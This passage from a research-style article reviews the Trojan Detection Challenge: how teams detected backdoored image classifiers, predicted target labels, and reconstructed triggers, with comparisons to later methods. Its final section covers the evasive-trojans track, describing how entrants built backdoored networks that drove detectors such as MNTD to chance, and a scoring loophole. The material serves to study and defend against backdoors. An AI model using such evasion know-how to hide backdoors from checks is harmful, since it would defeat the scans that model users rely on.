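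This method has difficulty with networks trained from random starting weights, because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the positions of the weights but not the function the network computes. Two networks that have learned much the same thing will usually have their neurons in different orders, so the value at position 5,000 plays unrelated roles in the two.

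Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the values in each block. For example, (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) in one network and (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) in another both become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4). After sorting, the first position always holds the block's smallest weight, the middle position its median and the last position its largest. Sorting discards the information about which neurons a weight connects, but it lets the classifier compare the distribution of weights across networks. Exness's summary statistics probably worked for the same reason, since a mean or a maximum doesn't depend on the order of the neurons either.

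The results below are AUCs, the same measure as AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Networks | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB (transformers) | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting raised detection on MNIST and the transformers from near chance to a useful level. It also showed that transformers carry a signal in their weights, which the organisers' account of Exness does not cover. The average across the four groups is 0.94, well below Exness's score, so the winning entry must have used something more than this classifier does, perhaps better-chosen statistics, pseudo-labels or trigger inversion.

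Huster and colleagues computed these figures on the 250 labelled training networks for each source, not on the competition's test set. They wrote that labels for the other networks weren't available, although the organisers had posted the validation answers on their website the February after the competition. They averaged over repeated trials, each holding out 10% of the networks. That is only about 25 networks per trial, so an AUC of 0.44 is best read as no signal.

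Some groups required only a few example networks to train the classifier, but in general the method needed about 50 to work well. In a TrojAI round on language models, Huster and colleagues had only about 23 networks for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly.

Sorting can also make detection worse. For TrojAI's eleventh round, the organisers of that programme fine-tuned the image classifiers from standard pre-trained networks, so the neurons started in the same order and largely kept it. Sorting discarded the information in their positions, which lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80.

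The method failed on TrojAI's round 13, which used networks that locate objects in images. The test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. Huster and colleagues' main version scored 0.52, and none of their variants scored above 0.56. Only one competing technique, a form of trigger inversion, scored above 0.8. Reese and colleagues report 0.75 for a detector built on layer statistics, which is more similar to Exness's method. It took about 34 hours to run, mostly because it extracted so many features.

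### Does the signal come from the trojan?

Round 13 raises the question of what these classifiers had learned. In the challenge, only the trojaned networks had been fine-tuned, with penalties for straying from clean networks, so the trojan was not the only difference between the two groups. A detector could score very well by using the weights to recognise this second stage of training, which the banned batch counter would have revealed directly.

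One result from Huster and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. On CIFAR-100, their classifier scored 1.0 without sorting, when it could only compare values at fixed positions. The triggers, the target labels and presumably the order of the neurons varied at random between networks, so the weights that implement a trojan should be in different places each time. A perfect score therefore suggests a difference across whole blocks of weights, such as a general rise or fall in their values. Extra training could cause that, as could the trojans if they all push some layer in the same direction. This is an inference from the scores, and nobody appears to have tested it.

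Other evidence suggests that the classifier detects the trojan itself. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95. They then trained the classifier on networks with one kind of trigger, a faint watermark or a checkerboard, and tested it on networks with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without. They had trained both the clean and the trojaned networks from scratch, so a second stage of training can't explain these results. But these ordinary trojans weren't designed to make a network resemble a clean one, so they may have been easier to detect than the challenge's trojans.

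There is also a mechanical reason for a trojan to mark the weights, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, set out for a network's final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features f, and the final layer computes a score for each label from those features. If the trigger changes the features by δ, the trojan works only if the target label t outscores every other label j:

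w_t · (f + δ) + b_t > w_j · (f + δ) + b_j

Here w and b are the final layer's weights and constant for each label. The clean features f may strongly favour another label, such as "stop sign", and the trigger has to overcome that. Training can make this happen by aligning w_t with δ, making w_t larger or raising b_t. Each of these changes makes the target label's parameters stand out from the other labels' parameters.

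Yu and colleagues found that the mark varied between networks. In some, the target label had a higher average weight, in others a larger constant, and in others only an unusual spread of weights. They combined several such indicators into a detector that reads only the final layer and takes about a millisecond per network. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 trojaned networks, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones.

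This detector looks for one label that differs from the others in the same network, so it is less exposed to the problem with the challenge's data. Longer or unusual training should affect all the labels' parameters to a similar degree, while a trojan with one target singles out a label. However, the trojan may not leave a visible mark, because an attacker who controls training could in principle keep the final layer unchanged and have the earlier layers turn the trigger into features that already favour the target label. Reese and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can adjust a network's weights to evade this kind of analysis.

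A direct test would be to put clean networks through the same second stage of training, with the same penalties but no trigger, and see whether the winning detectors flag them. Mazeika and colleagues report no such control. The result matters for scanning model libraries, the use they had in mind, because people often fine-tune and re-upload networks for innocent reasons, and a detector that had learned to recognise fine-tuning would flag those too.

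## Target-label prediction track: finding the class a trojan forces

In the target-label track, entrants knew that every network had a trojan. Their task was to name the class that the trigger made the network predict. For a traffic-sign network, they had to choose from 43 signs.

Knowing the target label helps a defender respond to the trojan and work out what the attacker intended. A trojan that makes the network classify every sign with the trigger as "no entry" would stop cars, while one that makes it classify them as a speed limit could send cars through junctions without stopping. A defender who has to keep the network running could double-check only the images it assigns to the target class. The label also narrows the search for the trigger from 43 classes to one.

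### The scores and what guessing would achieve

The test set had 250 networks from each of the four image sources, half with patch triggers and half with blended ones. The score was the percentage of networks whose target label a team named correctly. Random guessing would be right one time in ten on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one in 100 on CIFAR-100 and one in 43 on the traffic signs, so the chance level is

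(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/43) / 4 ≈ 5.8%

or about 58 networks out of 1,000. The accuracies in the table come from Mazeika and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HRI (1st) | 98.6% | 14 |
| PurdueRutgers (2nd) | 96.2% | 38 |
| Exness (3rd) | 95.5% | 45 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% | 443 |
| ABS | 41.6% | 584 |
| MNTD | 28.6% | 714 |
| Random guessing | 5.8% | 942 |

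HRI's lead of 24 networks is probably too large to be due to luck with this test set, but the seven-network gap between second and third place could easily be.

All three baselines did much better than guessing. Neural Cleanse predicted the correct label almost ten times as often as chance, but it was still wrong for 44% of the networks, so a defender could not have relied on it.

The baselines also finished in a different order than in the detection track, where MNTD led ABS by half a point. In this track, ABS beat MNTD by 13 points. *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* (mmazeika, 2022) announced the test scores for all tracks before the organisers had added Neural Cleanse and ABS, and described both as performing similarly to MNTD. In this track, however, Neural Cleanse predicted almost twice as many labels correctly as MNTD.

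A shortage of examples probably explains much of MNTD's low score. The organisers changed its final layer to choose among the possible labels instead of giving one suspicion score, so it had to learn what a trojan aimed at each label looks like. The training set had 125 networks per source, which is about 12 examples per label for MNIST but barely more than one for CIFAR-100. If the organisers drew the target labels evenly at random, about 28 of the 100 CIFAR-100 labels would not have been the target in any training network. The Trojan Detection Challenge website says entrants could combine data from different tracks, but this would have added only a few more examples per label.

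### Reading a label from trigger inversion

Trigger inversion avoids this shortage because it applies the same test to every label and needs no labelled networks. The defender searches for a trigger for each class, then predicts that the target label is the class that was easiest to reach, usually the one with the smallest trigger pattern.

Predicting the target label with Neural Cleanse is easier than detecting a trojan. In the earlier digit classifier example, the smallest mask had size 48 and the others ranged from 50 to 75. The detector flagged nothing because 48 was not unusually small. Someone who already knows that the network has a trojan can skip that test and name the label with the smallest mask. The prediction is right whenever the target label's mask is the smallest of the ten, even by a narrow margin. Comparing labels within one network also avoids errors from differences between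 networks, since some may need larger patterns than others for every label.

The method fails when a clean label is just as easy to reach as the trojan's target. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clean network that classifies artificial traffic signs. A small pattern resembling one sign's central symbol made the network mistake a similar sign for that one. The pattern worked without a trojan because the two signs looked alike. Shen and colleagues found that such false triggers rarely cause trouble when scanning for all-to-one trojans, since the pattern has to work on images of every class. But a 100-class network has 99 wrong labels, any of which might have the smallest mask.

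ABS can make a different mistake. It builds triggers only for the ten neurons it ranks highest, so it can't recover if the neuron that matters isn't among them. In one trojaned network from TrojAI, Shen and colleagues found that neuron ranked 134th.

### K-Arm: deciding which labels deserve more searching

The 1,000 test networks have 40,750 labels in total, 25,000 of them in the CIFAR-100 networks. A single machine searching the labels one at a time, at one minute each, would need 28 days, but the test phase lasted a week.

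One shortcut, which Wang and colleagues proposed for Neural Cleanse, is to search for a trigger for each label for ten steps, then continue only with the labels that have the smallest masks. This can discard the target label if its search progresses slowly at first. Shen and colleagues describe a 14-class network where this happened because the target label was not among the best five after ten steps.

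PurdueRutgers used a method that can return to such labels. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team combined parts of K-Arm, the detector that Shen and colleagues developed at Purdue and Rutgers, with parts of PixelBackdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) introduced PixelBackdoor, which searches for changes to individual pixels instead of a pattern and a mask.

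K-Arm takes its name from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler playing slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide coins between machines that have paid well and others that might pay better. In K-Arm, each label is a machine and each coin is one round of searching. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still works on more than 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the images without success.

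The method starts with two rounds for every label. After that, it picks one label at a time. In 30% of cases it picks at random, so that no label is ever out of the running. In the other 70% it picks the label l with the highest value of

A(l) = (|M₁(l)| − |M(l)|) / t(l) + β / |M(l)|

Here |M₁(l)| is the size of the first mask that worked for the label, |M(l)| is the size of its current mask, and t(l) is the time spent on it so far. The first term measures how quickly the mask has been shrinking, and the second is large when the mask is already small. Shen and colleagues set the constant β to 100,000. (They print the two mask sizes in the first term the other way round, which would favour labels that make no progress. Their explanation of the formula shows that they meant the reverse.)

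Suppose the search has spent two seconds on each of two labels. The first label's mask has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000, so its value is 500 + 100 = 600. The second label's mask has shrunk from 900 to 800, so its value is 50 + 125 = 175. K-Arm continues with the first label, even though its mask is larger. If that mask is still at 1,000 after 100 seconds, the label's value will be 10 + 100 = 110, and the search will move to the second label.

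Shen and colleagues tested how often this ranks the right label first, using 100 trojaned networks from each of TrojAI's first four rounds. After the search's first two rounds, the true target label had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of the networks, but by the end it did in around 90%. That figure is close to a label-prediction accuracy, which suggests that PurdueRutgers improved on the original method to reach 96.2%. The comparison is loose because the TrojAI networks differed from the challenge's, and some had trojans that affected only one class of image.

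### The saving on a 100-class network

Suppose a full search for one label in a CIFAR-100 network takes 20 rounds, so searching for all 100 labels takes 2,000. K-Arm's opening phase takes 200 rounds, after which the target label needs 18 more. If that label already has the highest value, K-Arm picks it about 70% of the time and finishes in roughly 26 more rounds, or about 226 in total.

In a less lucky run, nine clean labels might look better at first, and each would get a full search before the target label does. The later phase would then take about 257 rounds, for a total of about 457, which is still less than a quarter of the rounds the exhaustive search needs.

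The time K-Arm saves over Neural Cleanse tends to grow with the number of classes. On TrojAI networks with five classes, Shen and colleagues measured an average of 276 seconds per network for K-Arm and 624 for Neural Cleanse. On networks with 1,000 classes and all-to-one trojans, K-Arm took about five hours and Neural Cleanse about 61 hours.

K-Arm also correctly classified more of those large networks as trojaned or clean, 88% against 71%, although there were only 14 of them. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the way an exhaustive search keeps refining the patterns for clean labels until some are as small as a real trigger. Dropping unpromising labels early leaves fewer of these false triggers that could be mistaken for the real one.

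Most of the 226 rounds in the lucky case are in the opening phase, so Shen and colleagues added a test before it that takes less computation. They run the network on clean images and keep a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter of labels on at least 65% of the images. The test relies on a side effect of ordinary trojan training. Because the attacker relabels images of many classes as the target class, the network learns to give that class a slightly higher score even when the trigger is absent.

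With 100 labels, only 25 can be in the top quarter on any one image, so at most 38 can pass the test and remain for the search. On the 1,000-class networks, the test typically left about 20 labels, and the scan took under four minutes.

This test may be unreliable on the challenge's networks, which the organisers trained to resemble clean ones. Shen and colleagues tried to evade it by training ten CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on high scores for the target label on clean images. At one penalty strength, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, while the networks' own accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.4%. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether PurdueRutgers used the test.

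The challenge had only all-to-one trojans, so entrants did not face the hardest version of the problem. If a trojan might affect images of just one class, the defender has to consider pairs of source and target classes, and a 100-class network has 9,900 of them. Later methods still have to search these pairs. For example, the algorithm in *DISTIL* (2025), which reconstructs triggers using an image-generating model, works through candidate pairs one at a time.

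### What is known about the winning entries

The winner's entry is the least documented. Mazeika and colleagues don't say which form of trigger inversion HRI and Exness used, what else their methods involved, how much computing the entries needed, or what HRI stands for. HRI had a slot at the workshop to explain its method, but the NeurIPS page for the talks has no summary of what the team said.

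Exness probably relied on trigger inversion more heavily here than in detection. The summary statistics in its winning detector may indicate that a network has a trojan, but a statistic such as a layer's average weight would be much the same whether the trojan forced a 3 or a 7. To predict the label, the team needed a method that treats the labels separately, as trigger inversion does.

The organisers computed accuracy overall and for each image source. They would have used CIFAR-10 accuracy to break ties, but never needed to. Their report doesn't include the per-source figures, though the leaderboards they released in November 2022 may have. The overall scores still give a minimum accuracy for each source. If all 14 of HRI's errors were on a single source, its accuracy there would be 236 out of 250, or 94.4%. The same calculation gives at least 84.8% for PurdueRutgers and 82% for Exness.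 All three teams therefore had methods that worked on every source, including the 100-class networks and the vision transformers.

This may help explain how Exness detected trojans in the transformers, which the organisers' account of its winning detector doesn't cover. Pleskov recalled in Exness' own account that the team worked on all its tasks at once and that "solving one problem helped with another". A search that found the right label in at least 82% of the trojaned transformers could also have supplied a suspicion score for the detection track, for instance by measuring how far the easiest label stood out from the rest.

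The scores also show that the methods worked on both kinds of trigger. Shen and colleagues had designed K-Arm for small triggers and left large ones to future work, but half of the test networks had blended triggers covering the whole image. Even if all 38 of PurdueRutgers' errors were on those 500 networks, the team would still have named the right label for 92.4% of the 500. Either small patterns were enough to set off many of the blended trojans, or the team's changes to K-Arm made it work on large triggers too.

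## Trigger synthesis track: locating the trigger

Entrants could nearly always identify the class that a trojan forced a network to predict, but they had much less success in finding the trigger. In the trigger synthesis track, they received 1,000 trojaned test networks and had to mark the pixels that each trigger covered, but did not have to reproduce its colours. Every trigger was a rectangular patch at a fixed position in the image. A defender who knew that position could block the attack by covering that part of every incoming image.

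The server scored each predicted trigger mask by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask, which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the true patch is a 5 × 5 square, and a team predicts a square of the same size that is two pixels too far right and one too far down. The squares share 3 × 4 = 12 pixels and together cover 25 + 25 − 12 = 38, so the IoU is 12/38, or about 32%. With 10 × 10 squares, the same error would give 72/128, or about 56%. A 3 × 3 square that lies wholly inside the 5 × 5 patch scores 9/25, or 36%. A mask that doesn't overlap the patch scores zero, even if it is right next to it.

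### The scores

The table gives each method's average IoU, as Mazeika and colleagues report it.

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| HRI (1st) | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers (2nd) | 28.1% |
| Exness (3rd) | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.6% |
| MNTD | 5.5% |

This was the only one of the five contests where the winners were not close to the best possible score. HRI's lead over PurdueRutgers is too small to mean much. Exness did far worse than both, although it had correctly identified 95.5% of target labels in the related contest.

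The baselines may have done little better than marking the whole image every time. That strategy would score the patch's share of the image, which is 2.4% for a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image and 9.8% for a 10 × 10 patch. The organisers could use Neural Cleanse unchanged because it already produces a mask. They modified MNTD to output box coordinates, which it had to learn to predict from 500 labelled networks. They left out ABS because it was designed mainly for detection.

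The organisers' report shows the masks that MNTD and HRI predicted for four networks, with the true patches outlined in red. HRI's masks often overlap the true patch, while MNTD's rarely do.

An average IoU of 28.4% could come from a detector that places every mask about as accurately as in the example of the offset squares, or from one that is exactly right on 28% of the networks and misses the patch on all the others. A team that solved one of the four image sources perfectly and failed on the rest would average 25%, not far behind second place. Mazeika and colleagues write that the winner's masks overlapped the true patch "most of the time". If that holds for the whole test set, HRI's masks overlapped the patch on more than half of the networks, and their average IoU on those networks was below 57%. The organisers' report has no breakdown by source and no count of complete misses.

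### PixelBackdoor: changing as few pixels as possible

PurdueRutgers' entry used parts of PixelBackdoor, which Tao, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. They designed it to fix a weakness in Neural Cleanse, which multiplies a mask by a colour pattern and adjusts both at once. This search can get stuck, and it tends to leave many small mask values spread over the image. In one test on a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse searched for a pattern that would make the network classify planes as dogs. The pattern it found altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and worked on 66% of the plane images. Removing the faintest changes didn't lower the success rate at first, but the rate fell quickly once only about 150 pixels were left.

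PixelBackdoor has no mask. It gives each colour value in the image two adjustable numbers, p for brightening and n for darkening, and computes the new value as

x′ = clip(x + 255 · s(p) − 255 · s(n)), where s(b) = ½ (tanh(b) + 1)

Here x is the original value, between 0 and 255, and "clip" keeps the result in that range. The function s rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. It adds less than one unit of brightness at b = −3, about 128 at b = 0, and 254 at b = 3. The search therefore tends to settle where a pixel is either almost unchanged or changed as much as possible. If a single tanh function covered both brightening and darkening, "no change" would fall on the steepest part of the curve, where the search is unlikely to stay.

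PixelBackdoor searches for a trigger by minimising the network's error on the target label plus a penalty that roughly counts the altered pixels. For each pixel, the penalty counts only the largest change among the three colour channels, so altering all three adds no more to the penalty than altering one. This suits the coloured patches in the trigger synthesis track. On the plane-to-dog task, it found a pattern of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of the images.

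This procedure finds a pattern for one chosen label, so a defender who doesn't know the target still has to search the classes. Tao and colleagues put their search inside K-Arm, which chooses the label for each round of searching. On 300 networks from the TrojAI competition, the combination was 2% more accurate at detection than the original K-Arm, which was already close to 90%. Mazeika and colleagues say only that PurdueRutgers combined methods from K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. The team presumably did something similar to Tao and colleagues, using K-Arm to choose the labels and PixelBackdoor to search for the patterns.

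This kind of search looks for the fewest pixels that set off the trojan, and those may be only part of the patch. Even a perfect search would therefore not directly produce the mask the contest asked for. If 8 pixels of a 5 × 5 patch are enough, marking only those 8 gives an IoU of 32%, even though all 8 are correct. A team could do better by drawing a rectangle around them, since all the true masks were rectangular. Whether PurdueRutgers did so isn't documented.

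HRI's method is poorly documented for this contest, as it is for label prediction. Mazeika and colleagues say only that it included trigger inversion.

### Patterns that work but that nobody planted

The winners scored low here, although the same teams had near-perfect results in label prediction, which used different networks made in much the same way. This is probably because many different patterns can push a network towards the same class. If a team finds a pattern in the top left corner that makes a network classify images as "7", but the planted patch that does the same is in the bottom right corner, the team gets the label right and scores zero for the location.

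According to *Gradient Shaping* (2023), trigger inversion methods take the candidate with the highest attack success rate as the most plausible trigger. This rule favours the most effective pattern wherever it lies, so it does not prevent a method from choosing a trigger that the attacker did not plant. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, distinguish a recovered trigger's success in changing the network's answer from its faithfulness to the planted trigger.

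Patterns that work as triggers exist even in networks without a trojan. Tao and colleagues found the 39-pixel pattern in a normally trained network. They then searched a clean CIFAR-10 network for a pattern for every pair of classes, and these worked on 78% of images on average. Each pattern had to fool the network on images of only one class, while the challenge's triggers worked on all classes. A pattern that works on all classes is less likely to arise by accident, but ABS found one in a clean network.

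One way to recognise an accidental trigger is to check which neurons it works through. Ex-Ray, a method described by Reese and colleagues, takes clean images of two classes and finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes them. Swapping the activations of those neurons between the two groups of images also swaps the network's predictions. If a recovered trigger works mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural feature of the target class and discards it. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An entrant could in principle have used it to reject false candidates, but would still have had to locate the real patch.

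### How far specificity answers the objection

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that a perfect IoU may be an unreasonable goal, because an attacker who plants one trigger may inadvertently plant others. They said that training for specificity, which penalised a network for reacting to incorrect triggers, reduced this problem and made the task well defined.

The Trojan Detection Challenge website describes crude trojans as "activated quite frequently by randomly sampled triggers". With these, a team could find a pattern that works as well as the planted trigger and still lose marks for it. Training on incorrect triggers should remove most of these alternative patterns.

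Training can't remove every other working pattern, because the organisers could train on only a tiny share of the possibilities. A 5 × 5 patch with eight possible colours per pixel has about 4 × 10²² versions at each position in the image. A training procedure might sample these at random, but an optimiser uses the network's responses to search for patterns that still work, including ones that were not used in training.

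Specificity also makes the planted trigger harder to find. *Gradient Shaping*, as summarised by Reese and colleagues, found that a trojaned network's output often changes slowly around images that carry the trigger, so a search that gets close can follow the slope to it. When networks were trained to change their output more sharply there, the trojans still worked but such searches no longer exposed them. The challenge's training method probably had a similar effect.

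Work on object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them, shows how these difficulties combine. Reese and colleagues report that for highly specific triggers, a scanner called ODSCAN often recovered patterns with an attack success rate of only 50–70%, while accidental patterns in clean networks could exceed 50%. The success rate alone was therefore a poor guide to which patterns came from a real trojan. ODSCAN also used the detector's confidence in each object, and it restricted its search to polygons on the assumption that triggers were patches. Entrants in the challenge could have restricted their search further, to rectangles.

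The organisers' reply therefore justifies scoring entries by IoU, but it doesn't explain why the best teams averaged an IoU of only 28%. The teams' searches may have found other patterns that worked, or failed to find any good one. The attack success rate of the recovered patterns would help tell these cases apart, but the organisers' report gives only the IoU.

The difference matters to a defender who wants to repair a network. A common repair is to add the recovered pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network further. *DISTIL* compares several methods on an ordinary patch trojan in a CIFAR-10 network. Repair with Neural Cleanse's pattern cut the real trigger's success rate from 94.4% to 9.5%, and PixelBackdoor's pattern cut it to 15.2%, though the extra training itself may explain some of the drop. These results suggest that an approximate trigger can be good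 enough to repair an ordinary trojan. It would probably help less if the trojan were trained not to respond to approximate triggers, because unlearning the wrong pattern could leave the planted one intact.

### Trigger inversion since the challenge

Researchers have since tried to stop searches from ending on accidental patterns. DISTIL, published in 2025, restricts the search with a diffusion model, a program that generates images by gradually removing noise. Starting from pure noise, it adjusts the image at each step to make the network under test favour the target class over a chosen source class. The diffusion model has learned to produce realistic images, so the search is less likely to end on meaningless speckle. DISTIL also adds fresh noise to the network's input at each step, which disrupts patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly right.

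The table compares it with older methods, using figures from *DISTIL*. The first three columns give accuracy in telling trojaned networks from clean ones, and the last gives accuracy in identifying the target label. The networks in TrojAI's round 0 had five classes, while those in round 11 had up to 130 classes and up to four triggers each.

| Method | CIFAR-10, patch trojans | TrojAI round 0 | TrojAI round 11 | Target label, traffic signs with patch trojans |
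|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 76.4% | 75.1% | 52.9% | 65% |
| PixelBackdoor | 74.0% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 65% |
| K-Arm | 75.7% | 91.3% | 61.7% | Not tested |
| DISTIL | 94.9% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 80% |

DISTIL's advantage is largest on the hardest networks, but K-Arm still beats it in three of the six TrojAI rounds tested. Searching pixels directly instead of using the diffusion model lowered accuracy on round 11 from 80.4% to 57.4%. The full method takes an average of 14.4 hours per network on that round, while a version that tries only one source class for each target takes 0.2 hours. Its 80% on target labels is below the 96.2% that PurdueRutgers reached in the challenge, but entrants had months to tune their methods to one family of networks. DISTIL also reconstructed its triggers without clean images from the network's own domain, which it needed only to test how well each finished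 trigger worked.

The 2026 report by Reese and colleagues gives similar figures for methods from the TrojAI programme. The Purdue team's trigger inversion methods reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 in four rounds on image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. Reese and colleagues also warn that trigger inversion is difficult when several triggers lead to the same target label.

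*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect trojaned networks without searching for a trigger. The method takes images unlike those the network was trained on and alters them slightly to raise the network's confidence, which rises more in a trojaned network than in a clean one. It identified trojaned networks with 90.7% accuracy when a few clean training images were available and 79.4% without them, but it does not locate the trigger.

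These results cannot be compared directly with HRI's 28.4%, because they measure detection, label prediction or repair rather than overlap with the true patch. Overlap would often have been meaningless in TrojAI because, as Tao and colleagues point out, the triggers there could appear anywhere in the image, so a recovered pattern had no single correct position. *DISTIL* shows its recovered patterns beside the planted ones. The patterns from trojaned CIFAR-10 networks resemble the real triggers, and those from clean networks look like noise, but the comparison is only visual.

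## Evasive trojans track: building trojans that detectors miss

In the evasive trojans track, entrants took the attacker's side and tried to make trojaned MNIST classifiers indistinguishable from clean ones.

### The task and the server's procedure

Each team received 200 clean networks for reference and trained one trojaned network for each of the 200 attack specifications. A specification might require the network to classify any digit as a 3 when a certain patch appears in a certain place.

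The server first checked that the attack success rate averaged at least 97%. Because the rule applied to the average, a team could have included a few clean networks among the trojaned ones. A clean digit classifier gives the target label for about 10% of images, so a submission with six clean networks would pass if the other 194 averaged 99.7%. This would lower a detector's AUROC only slightly, from, say, 94.1% to about 92.8%.

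The server then ran three detectors on the submission and on 200 clean networks the organisers had withheld. The accuracy-based and specificity-based detectors apply a fixed rule, but MNTD needs labelled examples, so the server trained it on the submission.

Because there were so few networks, the server used five-fold cross-validation. It split the 400 networks into five groups, trained MNTD on four of them (160 trojaned networks and 160 clean ones) and tested it on the fifth (40 of each). It repeated this until every group had been the test group, then averaged the five AUROCs. MNTD was therefore always tested on a team's trojaned networks after training on 160 others from the same team.

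A team's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. MNTD's AUROC would have settled any ties.

Four days before the test phase, *Test Phase Attack Specifications Are Available!* (mmazeika, 2022) gave entrants a new set of specifications. Teams therefore needed a method that worked on new triggers and could not just refine a single set of networks. The server hid the test scores, as it did in the other tracks, but mmazeika pointed out that the starter kit contained code for self-evaluation. Teams could run the scoring procedure themselves as often as they liked, using their own clean networks in place of the hidden ones.

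### The scores

The table gives the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors reached on each set of trojans, as Mazeika and colleagues report it.

| Trojans | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Di Tang (1st) | 49.3% |
| NJUST (2nd) | 52.6% |
| HRI (3rd) | 54.2% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Organisers' standard trojans | 94.1% |

All three teams came close to 50%. The organisers' own evasive trojans did much worse, at 73.9%, but they left out one component of their published method, so the full method may do better.

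The order of the three winners means less. With 200 networks of each kind, a detector that guesses at random typically gets an AUROC about 2.9 points above or below 50%. The highest of three such detectors would average about 52.4% if their errors were unrelated. NJUST's score is therefore about what a team could expect if the detectors could only guess which of its networks had trojans. Di Tang's score is even lower, which could be due to luck, especially since the ranking used each team's best of five submissions, or to a flaw in the scoring rule.

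### Why MNTD's failure was surprising

The winning teams reduced MNTD's performance to chance level. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising because the server had trained MNTD on the same trojans it had to detect. To their knowledge, nobody had completely evaded MNTD under those conditions before.

Xu and colleagues had already tested an attacker who knew the queries and all the parameters of a particular copy of MNTD. By training against that copy, the attacker always evaded it, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success.

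Xu and colleagues then made the detector less predictable by giving its classifier new random parameters and tuning new queries to match. The attacker could still practise on its own copy of the detector, but not on the one the defender would use. Under this attack, the AUROC on MNIST fell from 99.4% to 88.5% for patch trojans and from 99.5% to 81.9% for blended ones, still well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

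Entrants in the challenge faced a harder problem in two respects. The server trained a new MNTD after they submitted, so they couldn't tailor their trojans to a known copy. It also trained MNTD on labelled examples of their own trojaned networks, whereas Xu and colleagues' randomised detector had learned only from ordinary trojans. To reduce MNTD to chance level, a team had to remove every consistent difference between its trojaned networks and clean ones that MNTD could learn from 160 examples of each.

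MNTD probably had enough examples to avoid failing for that reason alone, since it had worked well on ordinary patch trojans with even fewer. A larger training set might still have revealed a fainter difference. The test was also too small to rule out a weak signal, because a detector with a true AUROC of 54% could easily have scored 50%.

The organisers' claim to be first applies specifically to MNTD. In July 2022, *Game of Trojans* (2022) had already described trojans that bypassed another adaptive defence, a detector designed to be optimal against them, in 100% of cases. Sahabandu et al. (2024) still called the effectiveness of leading detectors against adaptive attackers an open problem.

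### A flaw in the scoring rule

The organisers wanted trojaned networks that looked the same as clean ones, which would give every detector an AUROC of about 50%. But their rule rewarded even lower AUROCs, so teams had an incentive to push the two fixed detectors below 50%.

Suppose the accuracy-based detector has an AUROC of 30% on a team's networks. Of the 40,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, it ranks only 12,000 correctly. Reversing its scores ranks the other 28,000 correctly, for an AUROC of 70%. This could happen if the detector treated low accuracy as suspicious, but the team had overcorrected and made its trojaned networks slightly more accurate than the clean ones. The difference in accuracy would still make the trojaned networks detectable.

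MNTD is much less exposed to this problem because, unlike the fixed detectors, it is trained. If a team's networks differ consistently from clean ones in either direction, training should teach it to give those networks high suspicion scores.

A corrected measure would count a detector's distance from 50% in either direction. If A is a detector's AUROC in per cent, its corrected value is

C = max(A, 100 − A)

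and the team's score is the highest C among the three detectors. Suppose one team's networks give AUROCs of 50%, 30% and 45%, and another's give 53%, 52% and 49%. Under the official rule, the first team wins by 50 to 53. Under the corrected one, it loses by 70 to 53.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and wrote that all the winning methods still outperformed the baseline trojans after accounting for it. They did not publish corrected scores or separate figures for each detector, but their statement implies some limits on the scores. If they used a correction like this one, and the baseline's score stayed at 73.9%, no detector can have scored below 26.1% on a winner's networks. Di Tang's corrected score must be at least 50.7%, because all three detectors scored 49.3% or lower. The true values could lie anywhere between these limits, so the corrected order of the three teams is unknown.

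In practice, a defender could not always exploit a reversed detector so easily. Standard trojans tend to lower a network's accuracy slightly, while an attacker who overshoots might raise it. A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect would have to treat both unusually low and unusually high accuracy as suspicious, and so would wrongly flag more clean networks.

### What the entrants may have done

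Mazeika and colleagues outline several of the winning detectors in their report, but they don't explain how the evasive entries worked. Research from the same month as the test phase gives some idea of the general problem. Di Tang of Indiana University, apparently the track's winner, was the first author of a paper on why some trojans are harder to detect than others. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, compare the job that a clean network does with the job that a trojaned one does. They describe each job as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y, and define the distance between two distributions D and D′ as

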